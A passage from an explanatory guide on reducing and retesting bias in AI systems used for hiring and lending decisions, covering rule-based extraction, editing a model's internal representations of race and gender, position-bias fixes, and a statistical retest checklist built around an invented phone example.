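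An operator can reduce this risk by having the model copy numbers, such as a credit score of 743, and the program apply the cutoffs. When a pair flips, comparing the two completed forms shows which field changed. Basu and Chakraborty used such comparisons to revise the extraction instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flips fell from five to four in 300 pairs, too small a change to show that the revision helped.

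The method works only if someone can write down and defend rules for each kind of decision, and those rules cannot handle cases their author did not foresee. A low flip rate is also not enough, since a program that rejected every applicant would have a flip rate of zero.

### Editing the model's internal representations

An operator that runs an open model on its own computers can change how the model represents a person while it reads the file. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender:

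1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as texts with Black-associated and white-associated names, and average the internal activity for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages as a direction, after adjusting for how much each part of the activity normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a new application, move its activity to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

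With $v$ as the activity, $u$ as the direction (scaled to length one) and $b$ as the midpoint, the edit is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, every applicant ends up at 3. The edit applies to each token at every layer of the model.

This reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, in the realistic hiring prompts where the anti-bias instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had computed the direction from other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

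Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, applied a related method to loan decisions. They added a correction to the model's internal activity, which reduced racial gaps by 33% on average and by up to 70%. They argue that telling a model to be unbiased may hide a bias without removing it. Karvonen and Marks's finding that the gaps returned in more realistic prompts supports this concern. However, an internal edit can also leave a substantial gap.

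Neither study tested an incidental attribute. A similar edit might work for tone, with a direction computed from formal and informal versions of the same letters, but this is a guess. The edit could also remove information that matters when the job involves writing to customers. Such an edit probably would not reduce arbitrariness, since there is no consistent preference to neutralize. Karvonen and Marks suspect that models have many less-studied biases, given how easily the well-known ones returned.

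There is direct evidence that changing the model can reduce the influence of file order. Du and Liu changed how a model connects the parts of a prompt and how it encodes their positions, then trained it to match resumes to jobs. When they moved the right resume through all 15 places in a list, the model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by 0.014, compared with 0.208 for a model that had the same kind of training without the changes. This takes more engineering than averaging over orders, but it avoids the repeated requests.

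Du and Liu also tried sorting the most likely candidates to the front of the list, where most of their models gave candidates more weight. This improved accuracy, but it relies on the position bias instead of removing it. A good candidate who is placed too low in the first sort is then at a further disadvantage.

### Retesting after the change

Suppose the lender in the invented phone test changes its system and runs the same 1,000 pairs again:

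| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only the iPhone version approved | 40 | 26 |
| Only the Android version approved | 22 | 24 |
| Flip rate | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Net shift toward iPhone | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

The net shift has almost disappeared, but the flip rate is not much lower, so the lender may have reduced profiling while leaving most of the arbitrariness in place.

Even the first conclusion is uncertain. If 17 pairs flipped in the same direction both times, then 45 flipped only before the change and 33 only after it. McNemar's test gives $12^2/78 \approx 1.8$ and a p-value of about 0.17, so the fall in the flip rate could be due to chance. To test the net shift, we can score each pair as 1 if only the iPhone version won, −1 if only the Android version won, and 0 otherwise. Comparing the two runs pair by pair then gives a p-value of about 0.07. A retest often needs more pairs than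 the original test because it has to detect a difference between two small effects.

A checklist for the retest:

1. Set the targets in advance, including the largest acceptable net shift, the largest acceptable flip rate and the smallest acceptable retention.
2. Use the same pairs as before, and add new cases that played no part in designing the remedy.
3. Run the old and new systems during the same period, since a provider may update its model between tests. Use the full prompt from the deployed system.
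4. Repeat the same positive controls and calculate retention.
5. Report the net shift with its direction and confidence interval, and check whether the remedy reversed it.
6. Report the flip rate separately, next to a new noise floor and a new paraphrase baseline.
7. Compare the overall approval rates, because a remedy can make the system more lenient or stricter with everyone.
8. Test the other attributes from the original audit, since correcting one gap may open another.
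9. Compare a sample of the redacted texts, rewrites or extracted facts with the originals.
10. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the remedy changes.
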